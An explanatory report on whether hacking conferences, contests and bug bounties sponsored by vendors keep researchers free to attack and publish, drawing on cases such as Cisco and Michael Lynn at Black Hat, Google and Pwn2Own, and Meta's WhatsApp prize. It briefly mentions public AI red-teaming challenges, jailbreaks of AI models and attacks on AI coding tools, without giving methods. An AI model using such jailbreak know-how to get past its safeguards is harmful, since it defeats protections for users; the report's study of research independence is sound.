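# Can vendor-sponsored hacking events stay independent of the vendors?

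## What is a vendor-sponsored hacking event, and what would independence mean?

A vendor-sponsored hacking event is a conference, contest or reward scheme where security researchers look for flaws in a product, or present flaws they have already found, with support from the vendor, the company that makes or runs the product. An event's sponsor is whoever gives it money, prizes, equipment, computing credits or access. The sponsor is often, but not always, the vendor.

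The arrangement goes back at least to 1995, when Netscape, which made an early web browser, set aside $50,000 for people who reported flaws in its software. According to Wachs's *Making Markets for Information Security* (2022), Netscape required the flaws it paid for to stay secret. Researchers had been embarrassing the company on Bugtraq, a public mailing list for software flaws, and paying rewards cost less than more bad publicity. Vendors have since become far more welcoming to hackers, but it is less clear how far researchers who take their support can still attack what the vendors would rather protect, and talk about it afterwards.

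### The kinds of event

The most familiar kind is the conference with sponsors. Black Hat, held every August in Las Vegas, offered more than 100 peer-reviewed talks and more than 120 sponsored sessions in 2026 (Black Hat, 2026). Its top-tier sponsors included Cisco, which had threatened to sue over a talk there in 2005. According to a description of the process from a year earlier (Black Hat, 2025), a review board picks the peer-reviewed talks. Officially, then, sponsors can buy their own sessions but have no say over those talks.

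At a prize contest, researchers break into listed products in front of judges. The best known is Pwn2Own, run by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company Trend Micro that buys reports of flaws. In Berlin in May 2026 it paid $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown flaws, as Childs reported in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, and the targets included coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. Trend Micro sponsored that contest but did not make those tools. A sponsor can also be the vendor of a target. In *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025*, Childs (2025) thanked Meta as a partner of a contest whose targets included Meta's WhatsApp.

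A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened one for reports of ways to abuse its products that would not count as ordinary security holes. Some bounties are private programmes, open by invitation only, and their existence and findings are usually confidential. Many vendors hire a platform, such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, to run their bounties.

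Platforms also run live hacking events, where hackers work on a bounty in the same room for a few days. YesWeHack (2026), a French platform, announced one for the leHACK conference in Paris that any attendee could join, with the target company's name kept secret until the start. Some vendors run their own events without a platform. For Zero Day Quest, Microsoft invites up to 45 researchers to its Redmond campus and pays for their flights.

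The newest kind is the public AI red-teaming challenge, in which people attack an AI system, with permission, to find its failures. Volunteers from the AI Village at the DEF CON hacker convention ran their first challenge in 2023 and their second in August 2024. Nearly 500 people took part in the second, and the village paid 48 of them a total of $7,850, an average of about $164 each, according to DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*. The vendors of the AI models gave participants feedback on their reports.

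### Why vendors pay and researchers come

Vendors get security testing cheaply at these events. DEF CON Franklin put the price of comparable work from a consultant at tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, and researchers at DEF CON often do it for free. Bounties add little to the cost. The median visible payment in the HackerOne records that Wachs collected for 2014 to 2021 was $300, and a vendor typically pays only when somebody finds something. The events also let vendors recruit and advertise, partly to the hackers themselves. Wachs found that companies published more of the reports they received when they were new to HackerOne and became more selective once they had a track record. He interpreted the early openness as a way to show researchers that the companies were good to work with.

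Vendors also have an interest in delaying publication, because a vendor that hears of a flaw first can repair it before customers or journalists find out. Customers benefit too, since publishing a flaw before a repair exists helps attackers. This makes the vendor's interest in delay hard to separate from the public's.

Researchers get money, access to systems and engineers they could not otherwise reach, and legal permission to do what might elsewhere be a crime. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 159 bounty hunters to rate 54 factors. Money ranked first among the benefits and learning second. When hunters chose between programmes, a promise of no legal action ranked fifth of fifteen considerations, and freedom to publish ranked twelfth. Akgul and colleagues also converted the ratings into a "worth"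 for each factor. The chance that a hunter prefers one factor to another is the first factor's worth divided by the sum of the two. Legal protection scored 0.098 and freedom to publish 0.027, so a hunter would prefer legal protection about 78% of the time.

Because the participants were already hunting bounties, the finding is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that vendors' secrecy drives researchers away. The paper acknowledges that people who never got into bounty hunting are missing from its sample. Researchers who refuse on principle to sign away the right to publish are probably missing too.

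It is harder to judge how much hunters care about their standing. Hunters in the same survey put reputation near the bottom of the benefits. Yet Wachs found that 79% of researchers with at least ten published reports linked their HackerOne profile to a personal site or another public account, compared with 33% of researchers overall. People may care more about being known than they say in surveys, or the more active researchers may have more accounts to link.

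### Disclosure, secrecy and permission

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw to the vendor privately and publishing it after a fix or a fixed deadline. After Pwn2Own, vendors have 90 days to release a fix before the organiser publishes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin*, so a vendor can delay publication for three months. Bugcrowd uses the same term for an arrangement in which the hacker and the company publish once the flaw is fixed and they have agreed on the content. This gives the company something close to a veto, because it can decline to agree.

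A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids the signer from revealing specified information. NDAs are common in private bounties, and a vendor can ask for one at a live event in addition to the platform's own confidentiality terms.

A safe harbor is a promise or legal rule that good-faith research will not lead to a lawsuit or, in the debate over AI, the loss of an account. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* defines good faith roughly as testing that is done to find or fix flaws, designed to avoid harm, and used mainly to make such systems safer. A company's promise binds only that company. In January, HackerOne (2026) launched a version for AI systems, which commits a company not to take legal action and to relax some of its terms of service, but only for systems it owns or controls.

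### Six decisions

In this report, adversarial independence means researchers' freedom to attack, judge and publish against the vendor's wishes without losing the benefits the event gives them. Keeping those benefits is the most important condition, because almost anyone can criticise a sponsor once if they accept losing them.

Whether an event has this freedom depends on who makes six decisions about it. The examples below come from different events, and in some of them an organiser with no product at stake makes the decision.

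| Decision | What to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who chooses the product under attack? | Microsoft picks the products open to attack at Zero Day Quest |
| Participants | Who gets in? | HackerOne lets a customer name up to five invitees |
| Rules | Which attacks count? | The Zero Day Initiative excludes most jailbreaks (inputs that get an AI model past its safeguards) from its contest for coding tools |
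| Judging | Who rules on whether a finding is real, and what it is worth? | Microsoft's own security team reviews the entries |
| Publication | Who controls whether, when and how findings appear? | Bugcrowd makes non-disclosure the default in private programmes |
| Consequences | What happens to a participant afterwards, and who decides? | HackerOne's *Live Hacking Rules of Engagement* set a permanent ban from live events for breaking an NDA |

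An event can lack independence even if the vendor controls only a few of the six, as the following invented case shows.

Suppose Halden, a maker of hospital door locks, pays for a yearly hacking contest at a conference. The conference's staff choose which of Halden's locks contestants try to hack. Anyone can enter. An outside committee writes the rules, a university team judges, and every contestant may publish their findings 90 days after reporting them, even if Halden objects. Halden's only decision is which contestants receive test locks and a developer account for the following year.

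Twelve teams enter the first contest. Ten report single bugs that Halden can repair. The other two publish papers arguing that the whole design is unsound and that hospitals should stop buying it. In January, Halden renews the ten teams' accounts and lets the two critical teams' accounts lapse. It threatens no one, and the two teams can still enter the second contest. They do, but they find nothing because they have never seen the new software. The other ten teams infer that criticizing the design could lose them their access. Every paper from the second contest describes a bug that Halden has already fixed.

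An auditor who checked the target, the entry list, the rules, the judging and the right to publish would pass this event. Halden got the papers it wanted through the sixth decision alone, because researchers look ahead. It could have achieved much the same result by inviting twelve agreeable teams.

### Three ways to lose it

Most people picture a loss of independence as open suppression, in which a vendor uses a legal threat, a contract or its influence over the organisers to stop a finding from becoming public. In 2024 two researchers told Digilock, which makes electronic locks, about flaws months before they were due to present them at DEF CON. According to DEF CON Franklin, the company sent a cease-and-desist demand the day before the talk, then withdrew it, and the talk went ahead.

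Suppression of this sort leaves documents behind, and sometimes an empty slot in the conference schedule. *Research Threats*, a public archive kept by the advocacy project disclose.io, listed 75 confirmed legal threats against researchers by July 2026, at events and elsewhere. One was from May 2026, when Microsoft responded to the publication of unpatched Windows flaws with a statement that mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit. The archive includes only threats that somebody made public, so it will tend to miss those that were most effective at keeping researchers quiet.

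A researcher can censor herself without receiving a letter, by dropping a project or softening a conclusion because she expects to lose something if she goes on. Evidence of this has to come from her, through confidential interviews or early drafts, or from comparing what she publishes about her sponsors with what she publishes about everyone else. Such evidence is recent. *Above the Parapets*, a post on disclose.io's blog, describes 2026 work by Sunoo Park and Daniel R. Thomas as the first qualitative study of how researchers experience legal risk. Researchers writing in Lawfare describe interviewees who abandoned projects or avoided whole areas of work. Some were "stockpiling" flaws, which means they had found them and told nobody for fear of the legal consequences.

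Pressure does not always work, as some of the researchers in the Lawfare account carried on despite the legal risks. It is hard to say how common either response is. Doe and Whittaker (2026), in *Under Pressure*, noted that nobody had systematically explored legal threats against security researchers, and began to fill the gap with a pilot survey of researchers and journalists. They promoted it largely through security news sites and social media, so the respondents were volunteers, and people who stood their ground may be more likely to volunteer. All of this work also concerns legal trouble. The fear of not being invited back next year is milder, and few people would think to report it.

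An event can also lose independence through the selection of compliant participants, without anyone changing their behaviour. The organiser or vendor invites people who are unlikely to cause trouble and stops inviting those who do. HackerOne's 2025 invitation policy leaves room for this. A customer can choose five participants for reasons "at their discretion", and every invitee needs six months without a conduct violation or an open complaint from a customer, plus a record of "positive behavior". However, these events have from 30 to more than 100 places, and most of the other routes in depend on skill or earnings. Detecting this kind of selection by a vendor would require several years of invitation lists, including the people it turned down, and a check on whether harsh critics came back less often than equally productive colleagues.

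An organiser can also favour certain researchers without intending to. For its October 2026 contest in Ireland, Pwn2Own admitted only people who had already earned $15,000 from the Zero Day Initiative, plus up to ten newcomers at its discretion. Childs (2026) explains in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* that the previous contest had drawn a flood of entries. That reason is believable, but the rule still favoured people with a history with the organiser.

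Self-censorship and selection leave little trace because they leave things out, and any omission can have an innocent explanation. Everyone involved can truthfully say that nobody pressured them. Public statistics do not help much. Wachs found that only about 9% of the 124,172 reports listed publicly on HackerOne had their contents disclosed, and the public list covers perhaps a fifth of all reports on the platform. These figures do not show whether vendors refused disclosure, researchers never asked for it, or the bugs were too dull to write up.

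### The case for vendors, and the case against

The best argument for involving vendors is that researchers need access to their products. A researcher can buy a phone and take it apart at home, but a cloud service runs on the vendor's computers, and testing it without permission may break anti-hacking laws. AI vendors can also close a researcher's account. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies implicitly threaten to ban independent researchers who demonstrate safety flaws. On this view, an event often can't take place legally, or at all, without the vendor.

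Vendors who take part sometimes have serious flaws in their products made public. In 2024, one brought a proposed mobile voting system to DEF CON's Voting Village, where participants found and demonstrated critical flaws in it. DEF CON Franklin published this result and thanked the vendor. The argument that events need vendors for access is weaker where the code is public, because nobody needs permission to examine it. At the same convention, a university team in a US government contest used AI to find a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used open-source database.

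The case against these events being independent is that the vendor's permission comes with terms, and the vendor has a stake in what those terms exclude. Whoever writes the rules decides in advance what counts as a failure. The Zero Day Initiative may have had good technical reasons for excluding most jailbreaks from its contest, but an AI company writing its own rules could exclude whatever would embarrass it most, and its product would then appear to have held up well. Legal protection does not solve this problem. HackerOne tells its customers that adopting a safe harbor does not change a programme's list of permitted targets, so a company can promise never to sue a good-faith researcher and still keep its weakest product off the list.

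## Have sponsors shaped what security conferences allow on stage?

In 2005 Cisco, now a top-tier sponsor of Black Hat, sued the conference over a talk by Michael Lynn about weaknesses in Cisco's routers, which direct internet traffic. This is the best-known case of a vendor trying to control what a conference puts on stage, but it is weaker evidence of sponsors' power than it seems, because Cisco's leverage came mostly from Lynn's employer and the law.

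### How Cisco tried to stop Michael Lynn

Lynn was a 24-year-old researcher at Internet Security Systems (ISS), a company that sold security products. *Router Flaw Is a Ticking Bomb* (Zetter, 2005) gives his account of how the work began. In January 2005 Cisco announced a flaw in IOS, the operating system that runs its routers. ISS asked for details so it could protect its own customers, but Cisco refused. ISS managers then asked Lynn to reverse-engineer IOS, which means working out how a program functions from the version sold to customers. Cisco had warned of a flaw that let attackers crash a router, but Lynn found one that he thought would let them take a router over. He said Cisco replied that this was impossible, and his annoyed managers made proving that it could be done his next project.

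ISS initially wanted to publish. By Lynn's account, the company submitted the talk to Black Hat itself, and its chief executive took him out for a beer to praise it. Some managers also wanted to give the working attack to the company's sales engineers, partly because it would embarrass Cisco. Lynn said he immediately resigned over this and stayed only when ISS let him decide who could see the attack. On 14 June, two Cisco employees came to Atlanta for a demonstration, and Lynn believed they saw his slides that day.

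About two weeks before the conference, Lynn heard that Cisco might want to join him on stage. Then ISS reversed its position and threatened to fire him unless he cut every mention of reverse engineering or canceled the talk. Cisco wanted him to wait a year, until it could release a new version of IOS. Neel Mehta, an ISS colleague, gave a milder account in eWeek's *Cisco Tries to Quash Vulnerability Talk at Black Hat* (2005), saying that the two companies had agreed to cancel or scale back the talk to give Cisco more time, and that Lynn had accepted this before changing his mind.

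Accounts differ on when the companies made that decision. A Cisco spokesperson told eWeek that it was in early July. Messmer (2005), in *Cisco, ISS, Michael Lynn and Black Hat sign legal accord*, dated it to Monday 25 July, two days before the talk. By then Black Hat had already printed the conference book. Cisco sent people to cut about 20 pages out of it, and Black Hat held back the CDs containing the slides.

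Black Hat's founder, Jeff Moss, agreed to remove the material. In *Implications of the Lynn Cisco Research, and Moving Forward*, Moss (2005) says that Lynn, ISS and Cisco had all asked for this, and that he could not properly assess their legal claims while running his largest conference yet. His explanation is plausible, and it shows how little time an organiser has to resist when a vendor arrives with lawyers the day before an event.

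On the morning of 27 July, Lynn took the stage to give a replacement talk about internet telephony. The audience booed. He then announced that he had quit ISS, and gave the Cisco talk. According to eWeek's *Researcher Defends Decision to Spill Beans on IOS Flaw* (2005), he admitted the next day to deceiving both ISS and the organisers about his plans. Black Hat deserves little credit for defying Cisco, since nobody there knew what he would do.

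Black Hat did, however, refuse to let Cisco and ISS give a talk they had prepared, which would have covered the flaw without showing Cisco's code. In *An Insider's View of 'Ciscogate'*, Lynn's lawyer, Granick (2005), understood Black Hat's position to be that the slot belonged to Lynn, so he could change his subject but Cisco could not replace him just because his original talk was about its product.

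### The lawsuit and the leak

Cisco and ISS sued Lynn and Black Hat the same day. ISS claimed copyright in the slides, which Lynn had made as its employee, and accused him of breaking his NDA with the company. Cisco claimed copyright in the fragments of its code he had shown and accused him of revealing trade secrets, meaning valuable information that a business has taken reasonable steps to keep confidential.

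The trade-secret claim was the strangest of these, because Cisco sold the software to anyone who bought a router. Its argument depended on the licence, in which customers, including ISS, promised not to take the code apart. Cisco treated anything learned by breaking that promise as stolen. Freedom to Tinker's *Cisco Claims Its Product is a Trade Secret* (2005) pointed out that this amounted to accusing ISS, one of the companies bringing the lawsuit. Granick also objected that California law specifically allows reverse engineering, and that breaking a promise not to do it is a breach of contract, which is different from stealing a secret.

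She was Lynn's lawyer, and no judge ruled on her argument because the parties settled within about a day. On 28 July the court issued an injunction on terms all the parties had agreed to. It required Lynn to hand over his Cisco material and stop discussing the presentation, and barred him from speaking again at that year's Black Hat or DEF CON. It also permanently barred Black Hat from distributing the video. Moss later wrote that the injunction came hours before the conference started, but Cisco and Granick both date it to the 28th, the second day of the conference.

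Cisco's *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005) called the lawsuit a last resort and said the company objected to how Lynn had disclosed the flaw, not to his finding it. This objection has some merit, since a working attack on routers could do a lot of damage, and a broken router is hard to repair over a network that has stopped working. But Cisco had released a fix months earlier. Lynn complained that the company had not told customers how badly they needed to install it, and he said he had left out the details an attacker would need.

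The attempt to suppress the talk also made more of the code public. Within a week, Schneier (2005) linked to more than a dozen copies of the slides in *More Lynn/Cisco Information*, while ISS's lawyers sent letters demanding their removal. The leaked slides were an ISS-branded version that showed the most sensitive code, which Lynn had blacked out on stage. Granick (2005) recounted in *More Tales From 'Ciscogate'* that Black Hat mistakenly left a copy on its own web server, and Black Hat's lawyer had to persuade Cisco and ISS that this was an accident. Schneier thought the talk would have been one obscure presentation among many if the companies had left it alone.

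### Was Cisco a sponsor in 2005?

It is not certain whether Cisco sponsored Black Hat in 2005. The best evidence is a 2006 remark by a Cisco spokesman, John Noh, in LinuxSecurity's *After Lawsuit Cisco Embraces Black Hat*. He said Cisco had sponsored Black Hat in the past, without specifying the years, but was buying the most expensive "platinum" level for the first time in 2006. Black Hat had sponsors in 2005, including one for a lunch on the second day, but that does not show that Cisco was among them.

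Even if Cisco was a sponsor, there is no sign that its money mattered. None of the claims in the lawsuit relied on a sponsorship contract, and none of Moss, Granick or Lynn described a threat to withdraw funding. ISS could threaten Lynn because it paid his salary, and it could claim the slides because he had made them at work. If he had been self-employed, there would have been no copyright claim over the slides and no claim about his ISS contract. Cisco would still have had its claims about code and trade secrets, which were harder to defend.

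The commercial pressure in the case seems to have been between ISS and Cisco. Lynn asked his managers at ISS whether Cisco was threatening them, and they said no. He guessed that the two companies were doing each other favours. If he was right, an outside company got a talk withdrawn without paying the conference anything. Vendors can do this to any speaker whose employer wants to stay on good terms with them.

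The aftermath looks worse for Black Hat's independence. The publisher CMP Media bought the conference in November 2005, the same month that Moss declared the legal fight over. eWeek's *Black Hat, DEF CON Founder Offers Insight Into Security Shows, Trends* gives the price as $13.9 million. Granick's *Dark Cloud Hovers Over Black Hat* (2005) noted that people disagreed about whether a richer owner would protect the conference from lawsuits or make it easier for vendors to influence. Cisco was a platinum sponsor in 2006, and Black Hat listed the company at that level again in 2008.

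Moss had said that the episode would not change how Black Hat chose its speakers. In 2009 the German researcher Felix Lindner, known as FX, gave a talk there about breaking into Cisco routers, which gives Moss's claim some support. A conference that wanted to protect Cisco could easily have rejected the talk, but one talk cannot rule out less visible effects.

By the summer of 2006, Lynn was working for Cisco's competitor Juniper Networks, and he got into Cisco's invitation-only party at Black Hat without an invitation (Messmer, 2006, *Juniper researcher Michael Lynn crashes Cisco party at Black Hat*). He had moved from looking for flaws to helping design products. He may have preferred the work, since he said he was enjoying it. Either way, one of the few people known to be able to break into Cisco's routers had stopped publishing about them.

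### Three disputes that were about money

Sponsorship and ownership were central to three later disputes, though in none of them did a sponsor remove a researcher's talk.

In December 2013 Reuters reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a secret contract to make a particular random-number generator the default in one of its products. Encryption relies on numbers that an attacker cannot guess, and cryptographers suspected that the NSA had designed this generator so that the agency could predict its output. RSA denied that it had ever knowingly weakened a product.

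RSA also owned the RSA Conference in San Francisco, one of the largest in the industry. Finnish researcher Mikko Hyppönen cancelled his talk there in protest, and about a dozen speakers eventually withdrew. Some of them spoke instead at TrustyCon, a one-day event that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, DEF CON and the security firm iSEC Partners held nearby in February 2014. Hyppönen gave his planned RSA talk there.

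RSA had not tried to silence any of the speakers who boycotted its conference. The boycott made their objection public, but it also took some of RSA's most determined critics off the programme, and they spoke to a few hundred people instead of many thousands. Boycotting was probably easier for Hyppönen than for an unknown researcher, who could not count on another invitation.

In 2019, Crown Sterling, a small Californian encryption company, paid $115,000 for a Black Hat sponsorship package that included a session on stage. Black Hat had charged $45,000 for platinum sponsorship in 2010. Crown Sterling's chief executive, Robert Grant, used the session to present supposed discoveries about prime numbers and a new kind of encryption. Cryptographers in the audience heckled him and said the mathematics was nonsense. Black Hat then removed the talk from its website.

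Crown Sterling sued the conference's owner for breach of contract, along with ten unnamed people whom it accused of disrupting the session. The company could still advertise that it had presented at Black Hat, and many customers would not know that the conference's review board had not chosen the talk. The lawsuit also shows that an organiser who removes a bad talk after selling the time on stage may have to defend that decision in court, which it would not have to do after rejecting an ordinary submission.

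At OHM2013, a hacker camp in the Netherlands, people argued about whether the camp should take money from Fox-IT at all. Fox-IT, one of the sponsors, was a Dutch security company that worked for police and intelligence agencies. Edward Snowden's leaks about NSA surveillance came out that summer, and many hackers did not want to be guests of a company they associated with surveillance. Some called for a boycott, while others came and set up a protest area called Noisy Square, with its own programme.

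The organisers had a reasonable case for accepting the sponsorship, since a camp for thousands of people is expensive and Fox-IT employed members of the same community. The critics were concerned that Fox-IT's presence would affect who came, so they did not need to show that it would interfere with talks. If the people most worried about surveillance stay at home, the programme becomes more favourable to the sponsor without anyone rejecting a talk. Noisy Square limited this effect by giving critics a place inside the event.

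### Who pays in 2026

Black Hat still depends heavily on vendors. Its 2025 sponsorship tiers included Titanium, with five companies, and Diamond, with nine, according to Black Hat. Some sponsors also help run the event. In 2025 Cisco was in its tenth year of helping to protect the conference's network, so Black Hat would have to replace that help as well as the money if Cisco left.

When a conference sells sessions on stage, a company that wants to present its product can pay for one and has less reason to lobby the review board. However, attendees may find it hard to tell paid talks from reviewed ones. The 2025 Main Stage, which Black Hat (2025) announced separately from the peer-reviewed talks, had speakers from Qualys, a Titanium sponsor, and from Splunk, which Cisco owns. This does not prove that they bought their places, since large security companies also employ many people worth hearing.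 To judge whether they did, an attendee would need to know both the sponsor list and how the conference chose its Main Stage speakers.

DEF CON, which Moss also founded and kept when he sold Black Hat, pays for its main programme largely through ticket sales, so it is much harder for a vendor to threaten the whole conference by withdrawing. But many of the activities happen in "villages", areas that volunteers run on subjects such as cars, voting machines or AI. Villages often raise their own money and borrow equipment from companies, as the AI Village did for its public tests of AI models, so DEF CON's ticket income does not protect them from their own sponsors. A small group of volunteers who can't run their activity without one company's product is probably easier to influence than the conference as a whole.

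The Chaos Communication Congress, which the Chaos Computer Club holds in Germany every December, goes furthest by refusing corporate sponsors. It runs on ticket sales and the unpaid work of thousands of volunteers. The organisers therefore don't have to justify a talk about a sponsor's product or worry that the sponsor will withdraw. Tickets sell out quickly, however, and speakers generally receive no fee, so the model works best for people who can work unpaid. It would be hard to copy without a club that has spent decades building up its volunteers.

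Refusing sponsors does not protect speakers from lawsuits. At the 2023 Chaos Communication Congress, which refuses sponsors, three Polish researchers described software in trains made by Newag that appeared to stop the trains from running after independent workshops had serviced them. Newag denied responsibility and later took the researchers to court. They returned to the Congress a year later to talk about the lawsuits.

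### Where the pressure has come from

In the best-known attempts to stop conference talks, the pressure came from employers and lawyers. ISS and Cisco used both against Lynn. In 2008 Boston's transit authority obtained a court order that stopped three Massachusetts Institute of Technology students from presenting flaws in its fare cards at DEF CON, although the conference had already handed out their slides. In 2009 Juniper withdrew its employee Barnaby Jack's Black Hat talk about cash machines after a manufacturer raised concerns. Jack gave the talk a year later, while working for another company. In 2014 lawyers for Carnegie Mellon University had Black Hat cancel a talk by the university's researchers about identifying users of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. The lock maker Digilock also made a short-lived legal demand before DEF CON in 2024.

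Employers played a part in three of these five cases, and legal action or threats played a part in three, with both involved in Lynn's. Sponsorship is not known to have caused any of them. These are famous cases, not a representative sample, so they can't show how common each kind of pressure is. They do suggest that an organiser who refused every sponsor would still face most of the pressure that has become public. Employers can also punish people for work not presented at a conference. In 2003, the security firm @stake dismissed Dan Geer over a report critical of Microsoft, one of its clients.

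The list also probably over-represents open suppression, because a sponsor's quiet influence would leave less evidence. Conferences reject many talks, usually for good reasons, and a reviewer who wanted to protect a sponsor could give one of those reasons. Detecting this would require several years of rejected submissions and reviewers' comments, to compare how conferences treated talks about sponsors' products and talks about other companies' products.

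Even those records would not include talks that nobody submitted. Lynn's case became public only because ISS changed its mind so late, after his name was on the schedule and his slides were in the book. If its managers had decided in the spring to keep Cisco happy, they could have given him another project. Black Hat would have had no slides to cut out of the book, and its reviewers would never have known about the talk.

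## What changes when a vendor helps pay for a contest against its own product?

A vendor should find it harder to influence a hacking contest than a conference, even if it helps pay for the contest, because a conference can turn down a talk for many respectable reasons, while contest judges can see whether an attack works. Pwn2Own, which began in Vancouver in 2007, is a good test of this because vendors have sponsored it, fallen out with its organizers and had their products hacked there.

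### How Pwn2Own works

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) publishes a list of products with a prize for each. Contestants pick targets from the list and arrive with an exploit, a working attack built from one or more flaws. Under ZDI's rules for its May 2026 contest in Berlin, a random draw sets the order, and each contestant gets three ten-minute attempts against an up-to-date copy of the product. The flaws must be new to the vendor. Winners give ZDI the exploit and a written explanation, and ZDI passes the details to the vendor to fix within 90 days.

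Contestants do most of their work long before the contest. Charlie Miller, who won four times, told Tullett (2012) in *Pwn2Own* that his first win probably took a week to prepare and his last about a month. Contestants therefore choose their targets well in advance, largely based on the published prizes.

ZDI has its own commercial interest in the results, because its owner, the security company Trend Micro, can use early knowledge of flaws. An earlier owner used the details to build protection into its own products, according to SC Media's *Hacking contest bifurcates in Vancouver spat*. ZDI therefore has a reason to want attacks to succeed, whereas a vendor running the same contest might prefer that attacks on its product fail.

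The vendor of a target formally makes none of the six decisions. ZDI chooses the list, accepts or refuses registrations, writes the rules and has the final word on what counts as a success. It has a lot of discretion, such as deciding during registration which supporting software counts as part of the product in the category for AI coding tools. But it is hard to deny in public that an attack worked when the contestant has just taken over the machine.

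Vendors have some influence over payment. ZDI may reduce the prize if a vendor can show that it already knew about a flaw, and the rules don't specify what evidence the vendor must provide. Childs reported that two teams broke into Anthropic's Claude Code on stage on the last day in Berlin, but each got half the usual points. One had used a flaw from an earlier attempt, and the other had used one that someone had already disclosed. The audience still knew that both attacks had worked.

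Contestants give up control of publication, mostly to ZDI. Their exploits and written explanations become Trend Micro's property. ZDI also largely controls any consequences afterwards, because it can keep a critic out of the next contest and a vendor can't. It used a minimum-earnings rule to exclude people from the October 2026 contest in Ireland. ZDI capped that contest at 80 entries and received more than 60, by Childs's count, so it probably had room for some of them.

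### Google leaves and comes back

In 2012, when Hewlett-Packard owned ZDI through its TippingPoint division, Google promised $20,000 in extra prizes for attacks on its Chrome browser. It withdrew the offer a few days before the contest. Google's *Pwnium* (2012) explained that it did so because contestants could win without revealing their full exploits, or even all the flaws they had used.

The argument was mainly about sandbox escapes. Chrome runs the code from web pages in a sealed-off area called a sandbox, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over the page and another to get out. Google wanted contestants to hand over both flaws, but ZDI would in effect let them keep the second to themselves.

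Aaron Portnoy, who managed TippingPoint's researchers, replied that vendors always received full details of the vulnerabilities found at the contest (Kerner, 2012, *Did Google Pwn Pwn2Own?*). Both statements could be true, because a contestant could explain one flaw completely and keep the rest of the attack private. TippingPoint also argued that hardly anyone would give up a sandbox escape, which was rare and valuable, for the $60,000 that Google was now offering at a rival contest, Pwnium. If so, Google's rule would have left Chrome with no attackers.

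TippingPoint was wrong about this. Two people gave Google full exploits that week, and Google paid them $120,000 in total. *Pwnium* (Evans and McCoy, 2012) says Google updated Chrome within 24 hours of each report.

The prize did not tempt VUPEN, though. The French company, which sold exploits to governments, broke Chrome at Pwn2Own instead and won $60,000 there without giving up its sandbox escape. Chris Evans, who worked on Chrome's security, complained in a blog post, *$60k is more than enough to encourage disclosure of full exploits* (2012), that VUPEN had used a flaw in the Flash plug-in that was already fixed in the next version. VUPEN had sold ZDI something that was about to become worthless, and got a lot of publicity for it. Evans was hardly neutral, having helped to launch Pwnium, but he had pointed out a real weakness in ZDI's rules.

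For 2013, ZDI raised the prizes to $560,000 and required working exploits. In *Pwn2Own Hacking Contest Bounties Exceed $500,000* (Lemos, 2013), VUPEN's chief executive said the company would probably stay away or "have to use some tricks" if ZDI shared VUPEN's full techniques with vendors. VUPEN entered anyway and won several prizes. Google also returned, announcing in *Show off Your Security Skills* (Evans, 2013) that it had worked with ZDI on the rules and would pay part of the winnings for every target, including its competitors' browsers.

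ZDI may not have changed the rule because of Google, since VUPEN's win had given ZDI its own reason to do so. Still, a vendor whose product was on the list had helped write the rules, so the contest lost adversarial independence. The change was probably also good for the public, because it most hurt researchers who wanted to win a prize and keep selling the rest of the attack, and browser users had little reason to protect that business.

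Pwnium gave the vendor far more control. Google chose the target, wrote the rules, judged the entries and required contestants to submit their exploits to it before anyone else. In 2015 it replaced the event with a year-round bounty. Willis (2015) explained in *Pwnium V* that researchers had to travel to the contest, and that anyone who found a serious flaw had a reason to withhold it until the next one. A commenter on Evans's blog had predicted this problem in 2012, arguing that nobody sane would accept Google's ordinary reward of $3,133.70 when they could wait a year for $60,000.

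These were good reasons, and users were better off if Google heard about flaws sooner. But the top reward in the new scheme was $50,000, compared with $150,000 at Pwnium in 2013, and Google reserved the right to change or cancel the scheme at any time. The change also ended a yearly event where outsiders could see whether anyone had broken Google's product. Google could do all this alone because the contest had no independent organiser.

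### A million dollars for WhatsApp

In 2024, ZDI offered $300,000 for a way to take over a phone through WhatsApp without its owner touching anything, but nobody tried. The following year, Meta, which owns WhatsApp, co-sponsored the contest in Ireland, and *Pwn2Own Returns to Ireland with a One Million Dollar WhatsApp Target* (Childs, 2025) announced that the prize had risen to $1 million. Synology and QNAP, which make storage devices, also co-sponsored the contest and helped ZDI set up their own products for it.

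Sponsorship did not stop contestants from breaking into both companies' products. The largest prize of the week, $100,000, was for an attack on a QNAP router and storage device.

A researcher calling himself Eugene, of Team Z3, was due to attempt the million-dollar WhatsApp attack on 23 October 2025. ZDI first blamed a delay on travel problems, then announced that he had withdrawn because he did not think his research was ready to show in public. He would instead give his findings to ZDI's analysts, who would assess them and pass them to Meta.

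Eugene gave a different emphasis in SecurityWeek's *Pwn2Own WhatsApp Hacker Says Exploit Privately Disclosed to Meta* (2025). He said he, ZDI and Meta had decided to keep everything private, that he wanted to protect his identity, and that he had signed an NDA. A WhatsApp spokesperson said more bluntly that Team Z3 had withdrawn because it "didn't have a viable exploit". WhatsApp had received two low-risk bugs, neither of which would let an attacker run code on a phone, according to SecurityWeek's *$1M WhatsApp Hack Flops* (2025).

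WhatsApp's account of two minor bugs is probably right. A researcher with a working exploit would have been giving up a million dollars, and wanting privacy doesn't easily explain why he entered a public contest. But in July 2026 ZDI's Childs wrote that the contest had come close to producing a working exploit, which is hard to reconcile with two minor bugs unless the missing piece was the difficult one.

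Nobody outside can check the only technical verdict, which should worry people who care about independence. It came from the target's vendor, which was also a sponsor, and the researcher could not dispute it without breaking his NDA. ZDI had planned its own assessment but is not known to have published one. A failed attempt on stage would have settled more. Childs recorded that in the same week a team tried to take over Meta's Quest headset in front of the judges and only managed to make it stop working.

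This doesn't show that Meta's sponsorship caused the secrecy. Any researcher can withdraw from a contest and go to the vendor privately, whoever pays for the prizes. If anything, Meta's money gave researchers more reason to attack WhatsApp in public. But a huge prize has some advertising value even if nobody wins it, and a private withdrawal lets the vendor keep that value without risking a public failure.

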